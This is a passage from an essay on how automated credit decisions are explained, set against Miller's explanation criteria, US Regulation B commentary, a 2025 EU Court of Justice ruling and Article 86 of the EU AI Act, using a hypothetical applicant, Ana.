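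Some single decisions also need more than an everyday explanation. Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow an example from Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides beforehand to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her final was the best in the class. The everyday explanation, "She wrote an original and thoughtful final", is not enough, because several students could have done that and only one could get an A. Similarly, if the lender had money for 100 loans a month and gave them to the highest scorers, Ana's refusal would depend on everybody else's applications. She could not work out what score she would need next month from any statement about her own record.

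Scientific explanations can be contrastive and selective, as everyday ones are. A partial dependence plot is a series of comparisons, and the ideal gas law leaves out a great deal. But scientists select what makes a difference across many cases, rather than what one person finds puzzling about one case, as an everyday explainer would.

### Explanations that do harm

Martens and colleagues argue that what counts as a good explanation depends on its purpose, its recipient and the context. They list seven faults: an explanation can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. Miller's criteria help with some of these. In one of the paper's examples, a rejected applicant gets a list of 100 important features, when it would have been much better to give a short contrastive answer saying that an extra $200 of income would have changed the decision.

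The criteria offer little protection against cherry-picking. Suppose a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her if her income had been above $3,000, her job tenure ten years longer and her loan $100,000 smaller. It keeps back another counterfactual, that it would have approved her if she were a man. What she hears is contrastive, selected and true. (Molnar's advice to keep explanations short would favour the one the bank hid, but the bank could defend its choice by saying that nobody can act on it.)

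In another example, a company explains that it flagged a card payment as possible fraud because the card was used in China within ten hours of a purchase in an American shop. The explanation is good by the criteria because it cites something unusual, but it also teaches a fraudster to space out transactions. The criteria cover the explainer and the explainee, but not third parties who might be harmed by what the explainee learns. Martens and colleagues also worry about the privacy of people whose records helped train the model.

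They also count wasted effort as a harm. If the card company explained every decision not to flag a payment, at one cent each for 100 million payments a day, it would spend $1 million a day on explanations nobody wanted. The company could avoid this expense by applying Miller's observation that people mostly ask about surprising events.

Most of these examples are invented, and the paper doesn't measure how often such harms occur, but they show that an explanation can meet the main criteria and still harm someone.

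### What the law asks for

Molnar's other exception would apply if a law required a lender to name every factor. Regulation B, the main American rule on credit refusals, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and requires only the specific principal reasons. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), it isn't enough to tell an applicant she failed to reach a qualifying score, so "Your score was too low" would not be an adequate reason to give Ana.

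As of August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, didn't require a specific number of reasons but said that more than four were unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must accurately describe factors it actually scored and include every principal reason. It must disclose a reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, such as the age of her car. But it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can simply list "length of residence" as a reason.

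The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can cite the factors on which Ana scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who just passed. The first method puts her missed payments at the top, followed by her income and loans. If Ben were typical of people who just pass, the second would list her loans and her years at her address, but not her missed payments. Either list would apparently be lawful, and the lender wouldn't have to disclose in the letter which comparison it had used. In the case of the misread dates, the second list would leave out the false entries.

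The commentary has a stricter rule for factors that trigger an automatic refusal: the lender must disclose them. If Dan's lender automatically refuses anyone with either of his two problems, it apparently has to disclose the failed address check as well as the missing account.

European law bases its standard for explanations on the right to contest a decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually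 applied" to their data.

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had wanted her to receive something close to a complete attribution: the formula, her data, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. But the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that sending somebody a complex formula, or describing every step, isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

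The person must still be able to understand which of her data the company used. If Ana's lender decided by automated means alone, a letter that mentioned only her missed payments would probably fall short. A better letter would say that the lender used her income, missed payments, loans and years at her address, and that she would have got the loan with an income of 60,000. (It is less clear whether the lender could just send her its rule, which is a formula, but a simple one.) The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an unofficial press release about the judgment, says that she should also understand *how* the lender used her data. She has a separate right to see the data, which would show her the two payments wrongly recorded as missed.

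A company can't avoid this by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it wants to protect to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. An official may then have the full account while Ana has the short one, which resembles Molnar's division between people who need every factor and people who don't. But the judgment requires this disclosure to a court or authority only when a company claims that something is protected.

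According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the European Union's AI Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organization that used a high-risk AI system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements. For Ana, the system's role would presumably include whether a loan officer had reviewed her score. Miller's criteria don't require that information, though she would need it to know whom to argue with.

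Ana may not be able to use this right yet. In the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules for classifying those systems apply from 2 December 2027. Annex III includes systems that control access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and credit scoring falls into that category. Ana could argue that the right already exists, and the lender could answer that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027.

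For Ana's refusal, the three sets of rules treat the criteria as follows:

| Criterion | CFPB commentary | Court of Justice of the European Union | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Allows it, and lets the lender keep the comparison to itself | Allows it, and a counterfactual may be enough | Allows it |
| Selected | Requires all the principal reasons, preferably no more than four | Limits it, since Ana must learn which data the lender used | Requires only the main elements |
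| Social | Allows tailoring, but a bare list will do | Requires an explanation she can understand | Requires clarity |
| Focused on the abnormal | Overrides it if a common feature was a principal reason | Has no rule | Has no rule |
| True | Requires it | Requires it | Presumably requires it |
| Consistent with prior beliefs | Overrides it | Overrides it | Has no rule |

One letter could probably satisfy all three. It would name the four features, identify missed payments, income and loans as the principal reasons, tell Ana that an income of 60,000 would have changed the result, and say whether anyone at the lender had looked at her application.
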